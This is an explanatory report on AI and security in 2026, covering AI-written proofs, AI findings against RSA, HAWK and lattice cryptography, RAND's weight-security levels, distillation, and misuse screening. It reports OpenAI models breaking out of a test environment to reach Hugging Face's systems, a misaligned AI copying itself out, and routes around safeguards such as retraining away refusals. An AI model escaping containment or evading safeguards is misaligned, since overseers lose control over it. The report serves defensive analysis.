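In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified systems that spread work across many computers. They found 16, none of them in the parts the proofs covered. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk. This is strong evidence that proofs rule out the flaws they are meant to rule out, but attackers will look for flaws in the parts the proofs don't cover.

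Verified software can still be attacked through the hardware it runs on. Rowhammer, for example, breaks the assumption that memory keeps its contents. Attackers can also deceive the people who use the software. If an employee gives a password to a convincing caller, a verified login system will let the caller in because the password is valid.

Engineers can narrow some of these gaps by using memory that detects and corrects many errors, and by tying logins to hardware keys so that employees have no password to give away. But each fix relies on its own assumptions, so even verified software needs other defenses.

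### What AI has done to the price of proof

The work needed to produce computer-checked proofs has fallen most in pure mathematics. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project, with five years' funding, to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first goal was to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof, written in 11 days by dozens of AI agents under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had produced one for the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and checking it exposed errors, most of them minor.

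Security engineers don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a sound proof checker rejects any invalid proof, whether the AI made a mistake or meant to deceive. They could therefore use an AI to write proofs about a firewall even if nobody would allow it to change the firewall.

People still have to check that the AI proved the right thing, and this is where theorems and software differ most. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line. It says that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and mathematicians have agreed on that statement for centuries. Nobody has an agreed statement of what a hospital's records system should do. It would have to specify, for example, whether a nurse from another ward can open a patient's file in an emergency, for how long, and who finds out. The answers depend on law, local habit and argument between departments, and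 they change. Each software update may also need new proofs, while a theorem only has to be proved once.

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust that supports proofs, and 27% in Lean. Newer models presumably do much better. But the programs were mostly small and the researchers supplied the specifications, so the test covered only the easier part of the job. Another obstacle is that ordinary engineers currently need specialists' help whenever verified code changes. DARPA's PROVERS programme is trying to make verification usable by these engineers.

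Some useful specifications need little debate, such as that a program should not read past the end of its data, or that a compressed file should come back unchanged. Translating an existing program also avoids much of the difficulty of writing a specification, because the old program can serve as one. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, announced in 2024, aims to translate C into Rust automatically, at the quality a skilled Rust programmer would produce. That quality matters because a poor translation could mark everything "unsafe" and gain almost nothing. If the original lacks a permission check, even a good translation will lack it too. The translation also has to differ from the original wherever the original had a memory flaw.

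*The Great Refactor*, a 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls for spending $100 million to convert 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust with AI by 2030. That is $1 a line, compared with about $400 for seL4, though translation provides a much weaker guarantee than a full proof. Anthropic offered the same amount in free use of Mythos Preview for finding flaws. Android's results suggest that translation is the better use of money for old code that handles data from strangers, because it removes nearly all of a program's memory flaws, including those nobody has found. However, volunteer maintainers would have to accept and look after code in a language they may not know, and many already can't keep up with reports of flaws.

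AI also makes ordinary code cheaper, so buyers may still choose it over secure code because of price. Suppose an ordinary program costs $1 million and a verified one $10 million. If AI cuts both prices by 90%, verified software still costs ten times as much, but the difference falls from $9 million to $900,000. More buyers would pay that, especially for a program that thousands of companies share. Customers also can't tell secure software from insecure software, which has long discouraged makers from spending on security. Proofs could help because a customer can rerun them on an ordinary computer, though someone competent still has to read the specification.

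The old objection that verified software takes many times the normal effort is therefore much weaker for small, stable programs such as kernels, encryption libraries and the software that isolates AI agents during tests. The objection remains strong for large systems whose owners can't say exactly what they want. New software also doesn't fix old equipment, which utilities are slow to replace.

### Mathematics that weakens encryption

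Verified encryption software also depends on some mathematical problem being too hard for an attacker to solve. For RSA, one of the oldest methods still widely used, the problem is finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Anyone can use the product to check a digital signature, but only someone who knows a secret derived from the primes is supposed to be able to make one. Computers use these signatures to confirm that a website or software update is genuine.

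AI has started to find weaknesses in methods like this. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found one in HAWK, a signature method that NIST, the US standards agency, was considering as a standard. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. In HAWK's smallest test version, the weakness cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it. This was close to the best possible outcome, because the AI found the weakness before HAWK became a standard.

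RSA is already in use. By early October, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria had shown how to forge its signatures without finding the primes. With 1,024-bit keys, an obsolete size, the attack took the equivalent of about 1,380 years on one processor core, compared with at least 500,000 years to find the primes, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The researchers wrote their code without AI. The attacker must send billions of requests to a service that will apply the secret key to any number it receives. Sending that many would probably get the attacker blocked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. Most systems also add fixed data, called padding, before signing, which makes the attack impractical against them.

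In November Google DeepMind's AI agents, supervised by specialists and working with researchers at the same two institutions, found a weakness in that protection. Padding does not make a forgery harder if an attacker controls about half or more of the block to be signed. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that the agents' method improved on the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. The agents also found a way to break many keys of the same length together, which cuts the average work for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30. Neither result threatens the keys of 2,048 bits or more that banks and messaging services use. Even the hand-written attack, where its conditions are met, would need about 2^90 steps against a 2,048-bit key, 33 million times as many as against a 1,024-bit key.

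Companies and governments were already planning to replace RSA because a large enough quantum computer could break it. NIST's main replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions). On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices by an internal Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind both standards. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers, cited in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, said that at the sizes people use, the attack would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) notes that the other three papers support the security of lattice methods. Still, Anthropic said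 the work lowered its long-term confidence in these standards. Steven Murdoch of University College London told The Straits Times that lattice methods have "no obvious replacement" (*AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*).

Two days later the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed that advice in a joint statement within hours. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed on "something" that was "a big deal", according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge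 encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026).

The agencies have not named the affected methods. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that the warnings came from unpublished results at both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, and that Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they were moving away from P-256. P-256 is a widely used method based on elliptic curves, a different family of mathematical problems from lattices. The NSA's guidance also weakly suggests that elliptic-curve methods are affected. It tells operators to remove several methods common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe any of the methods to be removed as broken.

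So far the companies have warned governments before publishing, which gives defenders time. Another developer with an equally capable model might keep such a discovery for its own use. Breaking one encryption method could also weaken many barriers at once, since the same method may protect a company's logins, backups and software updates.

### Replacing old encryption

An organisation first has to find out where it uses encryption. This includes websites, remote logins, wi-fi, identity cards and the signatures on its software, many from different suppliers. The quickest improvement is often on web servers. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* explains that servers running TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, can combine an old method with a new one. Combining them is a sensible precaution while lattice methods are young,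 because an attacker must break both. Administrators also have to switch off the old settings, because an attacker may otherwise trick two computers into using the weaker method alone.

Agreeing on a key with a common form of ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, takes 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). Laptops handle the extra data easily, but some network equipment splits or mishandles the longer messages.

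Signatures take more work, because the organisation must set up new authorities to vouch for identities, reissue the certificates that prove them, and sign its software again. Until then, someone who could forge an old signature could send its computers a malicious update that they would accept as genuine.

Progress is uneven. More than 35% of human web traffic through Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption in 2025, and 73% did by December 2026, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Much of that adoption came from a few browser makers and network companies updating on everyone's behalf. The figures cover the secrecy of web connections, not signatures, which Cloudflare began its main push to replace only in 2025. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to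 replace those systems' signatures, and until 2035 to finish the rest. The NSA once estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

Protecting secrets is more urgent than those deadlines suggest, because spies already copy encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and nothing done afterwards can protect those copies. Suppose a hospital needs its records to stay private for 20 years and takes five years to replace its encryption. The old encryption must then hold for 25 years from the start of the replacement, because the hospital will still be using it to send records just before it finishes.

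To avoid repeating all this when the next method fails, NIST recommends "crypto agility", the ability to replace encryption methods while a system keeps running. Software makers can provide it by keeping the encryption in one replaceable component, so that a change doesn't mean rewriting every program. Hardware is harder to change, because many devices check the signatures on their updates with a method fixed in a chip at the factory. If someone learns to forge those signatures, the maker can't safely repair the device with an update, and the owner has to isolate or replace it.

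## Keeping the strongest models from theft and misuse

Developers encrypt the weights of their models, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. The security of the weights then depends on who can access that computer and how much those people can copy from it. Customers don't have access to the weights because they use the model through a service that the developer controls.

### What a thief gains

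When a customer asks a commercial model a question, programs called classifiers usually check both the question and the answer for signs of misuse, such as a request to write malware, and can block the exchange. The developer may also keep records that help its staff find suspicious accounts. These safeguards run on the developer's servers, separately from the model, so they don't apply to someone who runs a stolen copy elsewhere.

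Developers also train models to refuse some requests. This behavior is encoded in the weights, so someone who steals them can remove most of it with a little more training, at a tiny fraction of what the developer spent.

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026 but lets only invited organisations use Claude Mythos 5. The two models have the same weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a 186-page company document. They differ only in their outer programs, because Fable 5 has classifiers that block more, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

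According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and computing power to run it. The architecture is the way the model's parts connect, and the thief might work it out from the weights. RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than a cent per thousand words, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. The weights fill terabytes and need specialised chips, so a company or a state could use them more easily than a lone criminal, though a criminal could rent the chips. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one model, among the most capable of its time, that had leaked irreversibly.

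### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing or guessing login details
- undermining the access controls themselves
- going around those controls, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks
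- physical break-ins
- compromising suppliers
- bribing, threatening or planting staff

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against some real system. Strong defenses against one category of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another. For example, perfect software won't stop an engineer who has taken a bribe. RAND therefore defined its security levels by the attackers a developer can probably stop, and listed the measures it thought each level needed. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

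| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | Regular updates, a second proof of identity at login, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logs of every sensitive action, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
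| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, encryption while the model runs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

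The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the group of servers running the model can send out only one megabyte a second. That is enough for more than 150,000 words of answers every second, but a thief who took over the whole connection would need 23 days to copy the weights. The limit protects a very popular model less well, because the developer needs more groups of servers to run it. With 100 groups, a thief who controlled them all could copy a different piece of the weights from each and finish in under six hours. The experts argued heatedly about this measure, which some thought extremely useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very disruptive.

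They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number had to fall to the low tens, and others thought that unnecessary or impossible. On the highest security levels, some believed that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They agreed much more about the lower levels and about the danger from insiders.

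RAND's lists of measures may be out of date because they reflect its assessment of what attackers could do in 2024. Anthropic warned in September 2026 that hackers working alone can now mount attacks that used to require a state-backed group, according to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026). If so, a company could implement every measure on RAND's SL3 list and still not stop the criminals SL3 is meant to keep out.

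### A standard for the highest level

RAND said in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from the leading AI laboratories. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March 2026. The draft is meant to defend against the equivalent of 1,000 attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

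Under the draft, the developer trains its most important models and uses them internally on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that staff have tested and signed may run in an enclave, and a physical limit on the enclave's connection stops anyone from sending the weights out even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. AI models can still run research experiments, but only in confined areas outside the enclaves.

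The rooms are shielded against radio leaks and have no wireless devices and almost no windows. At least two people with the highest clearance must always be present, and everyone else needs an escort. The developer also has to check all data from outside for hidden attacks on its models. According to the draft, nobody knows how to do that reliably against a skilled attacker.

The draft concentrates on work that developers must begin years in advance. Shielded buildings take time to build, and a company can't vet a large staff in a few weeks. Chips may take the longest, because the standard calls for AI chips that keep the weights safe even from someone who controls the computer around them, and chipmakers need years to add such features. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still relied on the ordinary processor beside them for some of this protection, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to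 withstand physical attack. The task force wants developers to do the slow work now, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Security Level 5 (SL5) may still arrive too late. The draft is mainly concerned with a laboratory close to automating AI research, which OpenAI expects to do by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present path, automated research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

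An isolated network also can't serve the public. RAND wrote that developers would need more research before they could sell access to a model secured at SL5. A company could keep its newest model in an enclave and sell a somewhat weaker one from ordinary data centres, but the weaker model might still be well worth stealing. The draft treats a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider and says many of the same defences apply, but it leaves measures designed for that threat to later versions.

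A private company may be unable to settle some other questions. The task force isn't sure that private vetting can catch a foreign agent without government help. It also doesn't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves well enough. If no one can, developers may be unable to train one model across several sites.

### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national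 security adviser, who thinks the government should require the labs to do much more.

Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and called it a matter of national security requiring industry and government to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to Protothema. Anthropic also said it had moved dozens of employees to security work and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Ynet reports.

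Anthropic had already said much the same about its own defences in its August report. It said it designed its current protections against criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It also said that neither its protections nor any other leading developer's cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. The evidence for the Financial Times' rating is therefore fairly strong for Anthropic and weaker for OpenAI.

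OpenAI and Anthropic have both improved their security. When RAND published its security levels, it named seven priorities, such as keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely watched systems and cutting the number of people with access. None was in wide use, although RAND thought all seven were achievable within a year. By July 2025 OpenAI was keeping internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and letting employees see only the projects they had clearance for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in April, in which the company cut the number of accounts with permanent access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's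 August report lists ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people, but the company blacked out caveats on six of them in the public version and did not identify which six.

The Financial Times report contains no evidence that anyone has stolen either company's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, since RAND notes that most intrusions by highly capable groups go undiscovered for years.

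### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

People have already used a restricted model without permission. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. They kept using it regularly, though not for hacking, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. Anthropic said the access came through a supplier's systems and that it saw no sign the intruders had gone further, according to The Next Web.

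Anthropic's August report probably describes the same incident. Contractors at firms that label data for the company used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a password that lets a program use the model. The key worked for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and it says nobody reached the weights or any customer's data.

The intruders used a contractor's position and a flaw at a supplier, both among the oldest ways into a company, and needed no advanced hacking to get past a restriction that Anthropic had presented as important to the world's security. But because the model had never left its servers, Anthropic could end their access as soon as it found out, which it could not have done if they had stolen a copy.

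### Copying a model without its weights

A rival can also learn how a developer built its model. A better training method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and data limits are useless against the theft of something that small. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to such methods, counted 44 ways to steal them and proposed five further security levels.

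The main recommendation is to compartmentalise research so that few people know all of an important method. The lower security levels mostly extend ordinary business security, while the higher ones could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and conversation between colleagues. Researchers who can't discuss their work will make slower progress, so companies may resist compartmentalisation more than securing the model weights. A stolen idea is less immediately dangerous than stolen weights because the thief still has to train a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

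Rivals can also copy a strong model through distillation, which means collecting its answers to a huge number of questions and training another model to give similar ones. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. RAND counts distilling someone else's model among its 38 kinds of theft, but secure storage can't prevent it because distillation needs only the model's answers, which the company sells.

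On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the companies used intermediaries and misused accounts to get around the developers' restrictions. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Qubit reports that Anthropic separately attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, more than 1.6 million a day, to Alibaba.

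Just Security explains that a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability while losing some of its safeguards, and that the developer of the copy may then publish its weights for anyone to download.

Anthropic tries to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It shows a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also rewrites much of the text the main model produces between steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on Fable 5's output. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defences are "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

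Governments may not be able to do much more. The United States promised in the spring to act against distillation, but Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that its plan would worry Chinese laboratories. Better protection of the weights could also make distillation more attractive. Conversely, Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more tempting as it closes legitimate-looking ways to extract a model's abilities.

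### Deciding who may use a model

Hacking is hard to police because a security tester and a thief may both ask a model to write an exploit for the same flaw. Even with a good classifier, refusing such requests blocks many honest users. Suppose customers send a million requests about security, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others will block 95 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but malicious requests are probably a small minority. Developers have two main ways to reduce this problem.

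AI companies can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Most of the 20,000 honest users still get a usable answer, and the criminals get help they could have found anyway. In February 2026, OpenAI started redirecting suspicious requests sent to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic later did the same with some requests when it launched Fable 5.

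The other way is to find out who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which also began in February, lets security professionals prove their identity and lets companies apply on behalf of whole teams. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less security work, for users who pass stricter checks. Anthropic is more selective and invites organisations to use its Mythos models, starting with Glasswing's partners.

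Checking a user's identity reveals little about what they intend, and attackers can steal an honest user's password. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use stolen accounts and API keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. A campaign may consist of a hundred requests that each look innocent. The company is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none. Hospitals and banks with strict privacy rules may object.

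Vetting is especially important for Mythos 5, because it runs without the classifiers that block hacking on Anthropic's other models. At the end of August the company was still writing safety practices for the organisations that use it. If one of them has a dishonest employee or a careless supplier, there is little else to prevent misuse.

### How well the screening works

Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking to biological research. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This could mean that the stronger controls on those models work, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months, the report covers only selected cases, and the company can't report misuse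 it didn't detect.

A researcher in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its service used rented servers to get around the restriction, and spent weeks having Claude plan experiments. According to Qubit, the experiments were meant to adapt bird flu to mammals. This was one of five cases in which Anthropic caught people using its models for research that could lead to biological weapons.

A more worrying failure involved no attacker. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, vetted only by the firms that hired them. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged,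 which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months.

Anthropic later had another model search the conversations it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 conversations, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. It also argues that a few exchanges would not give anyone much help with a weapon. This is reassuring about these contractors, but it is very little evidence of how well the classifiers work, since they weren't running. Outsiders could learn more by hiring testers to apply for restricted access under false identities and spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests.

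### How long the lead lasts

All these controls lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally capable model. The most useful measure of how long that takes is AISI's July estimate that open-weight models hack about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Anthropic also found a gap on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, where the open-weight models it tested typically performed between its mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos class.

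Developers of open-weight models can try to leave out dangerous skills. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal doubled the model's failure rate, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the new model kept more than four fifths of the improvement. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Anyone has been able to download the weights since 4 November, and a criminal could train the model on the removed material.

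Kimi's score doesn't prove that it matches Mythos Preview, since some hacking tests are much easier than others. But the timing roughly fits AISI's estimate, since 4 to 7 months after Mythos Preview was announced is early August to early November. Moonshot is one of the companies the US agencies accused of distillation. If the accusation is right, open-weight models catch up as fast as they do partly by copying, and better defences against distillation could lengthen the delay.

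What defenders can do in 4 to 7 months depends on who they are. A large software maker can search its main products with the new model and send out several monthly rounds of patches. A hospital can take forgotten login pages offline and give its staff hardware security keys. A utility might separate the networks at one or two plants. Nobody can replace a country's old encryption or industrial controllers in that time.

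Volunteer projects would fix only a small part of their backlog during the delay. The counts on Anthropic's dashboard imply about 100 patches a month, or 400 to 700 over the delay, while 4,458 flaws were waiting in November. Clearing that backlog would take almost four years, or somewhat less allowing for duplicates, even if nobody reported new flaws. Doubling the rate of repair would fix as many flaws as doubling the delay, and paying maintainers looks much easier than holding back every developer of open-weight models.

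If the delay stays at 4 to 7 months and developers keep giving defenders early access, defenders will keep this head start throughout the race, with better tools than people who rely on downloaded models. They lose that advantage against anyone who steals the newest model, and against everyone if the thief publishes it. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so protection at SL4 or SL5 mainly affects what rival states can do. SL3 matters more for keeping a model from criminals and terrorists until an open-weight equivalent appears, and the leading developers may not have fully reached that level.

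A few months' delay helps much less against biological weapons. Software makers can use the time to fix the flaws a model finds, but better vaccines or air filters take years to reach most people.

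## How security affects the race to build AI

Security work can slow AI development, although people usually propose it because they think nobody can slow AI down. In 2026, it slowed both of the leading American developers, but only by weeks. Security also changes how much a developer risks by waiting, and what a rival can do to stop that developer.

### The cost in time

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped its strongest models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to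 release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold as of 18 August. OpenAI prioritised moving safety and alignment research to more secure systems, so the disruption may have delayed other research for longer.

Some security measures use computing power for as long as they are in place. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model runs it covers. If those runs took half of a laboratory's computing power, monitoring would take another tenth of the total.

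Anthropic's security effort in the spring had a similar effect. The company reassigned product engineers, stopped work on most new features, and moved some researchers out of model training. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria, and most had met them by early summer.

Anthropic's December statement to the press mentioned a six-week training delay, which its chief executive had already discussed in an essay published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. More than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, are joining the dozens already working on safety and security. Anthropic is building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing outside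 software with its own. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a fairly large concession by the industry's standards. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now forgoes about as much progress on those tasks as a twelve-week delay did then. But smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety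 work*, so the finished model may be less than six weeks late. Security accounts for only part of the delay, because some of the time is for alignment.

Earlier in the year Anthropic had been much more doubtful about acting alone. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that the company replaced its safety tripwires with public risk reports, citing a "collective action problem" in which one developer pauses while others carry on. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company that invests heavily in security by itself also loses ground to its competitors. He wants the US government to develop the tools for SL5 in advance and leave open when to use them. He is right that developing the tools would not in itself slow anyone down, but using them probably would. According to ynet, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the Financial Times that the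 necessary limits on staff access and changes to suppliers would cost money and could slow development.

Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can accept a short delay without waiting for its rivals. Its shares even rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence of what investors think about safety. A year's delay would be harder for a company to accept alone. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed getting that time through coordination, first among democratic countries and then with China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, while Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".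 Unless governments change their minds, security work is likely to slow the leaders by only weeks or months.

### Releasing later is not pausing

Anthropic has also held back the general release of some advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei still considers a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is consistent with delaying a release. In a staged release, such as Project Glasswing, the developer gives a finished model to selected defenders before selling it to everyone else. Meanwhile, the developer can keep training its next model and can use the withheld model to help.

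The difference matters if each model finds new flaws. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, and the maintainers of some software need six months to fix the flaws each one finds. Holding every model back for six months gives them enough time to fix the first model's flaws. But when the second model is finished, they still have two months of work left, and they fall another two months behind with each later model. They could keep up if the developer finished a model only every six months. Staged release therefore works best when defenders can clear the backlog before the next model is ready. A rich software maker may be able to do this, but a volunteer project usually can't.

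Staged release also does not prevent an AI from causing harm inside the laboratory before anyone outside has used it. To address this, Anthropic is trying a measure closer to a pause. When a newly trained model advances the company's capabilities, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to help develop more powerful models, so that researchers can examine it first. Amodei wants an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for such work across the industry. That would slow development itself, and by more than the training delay if it applied to every generation of models.

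### Would a secure leader wait?

Forethought and others hope that strong security will make developers more willing to hold back. For example, a developer that is nine months ahead of a foreign rival might want to spend three of those months on testing. If nobody can steal its model, it will still be about six months ahead when it finishes. But if spies copy the model on the first day, the rival catches up immediately and can use the three months to move ahead. A developer that expects theft therefore has good reason to skip the tests.

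Better security lengthens a developer's lead only over rivals that depend on theft. Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies, which are rarely more than a few months behind and do their own research, so better security does not lengthen Anthropic's lead over them. Rivals that can no longer steal a model can also distil it through its public service or spend more on their own research.

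Security could make the race fiercer, because being first is worth much more if a rival can't steal the result a week later. Perfect security would also remove one argument against racing China, which is that China will soon have whatever American companies build. Security probably calms the race overall when one developer is well ahead and wants to be careful, and intensifies it when several are level and each thinks it could win. The second situation fits the American companies better.

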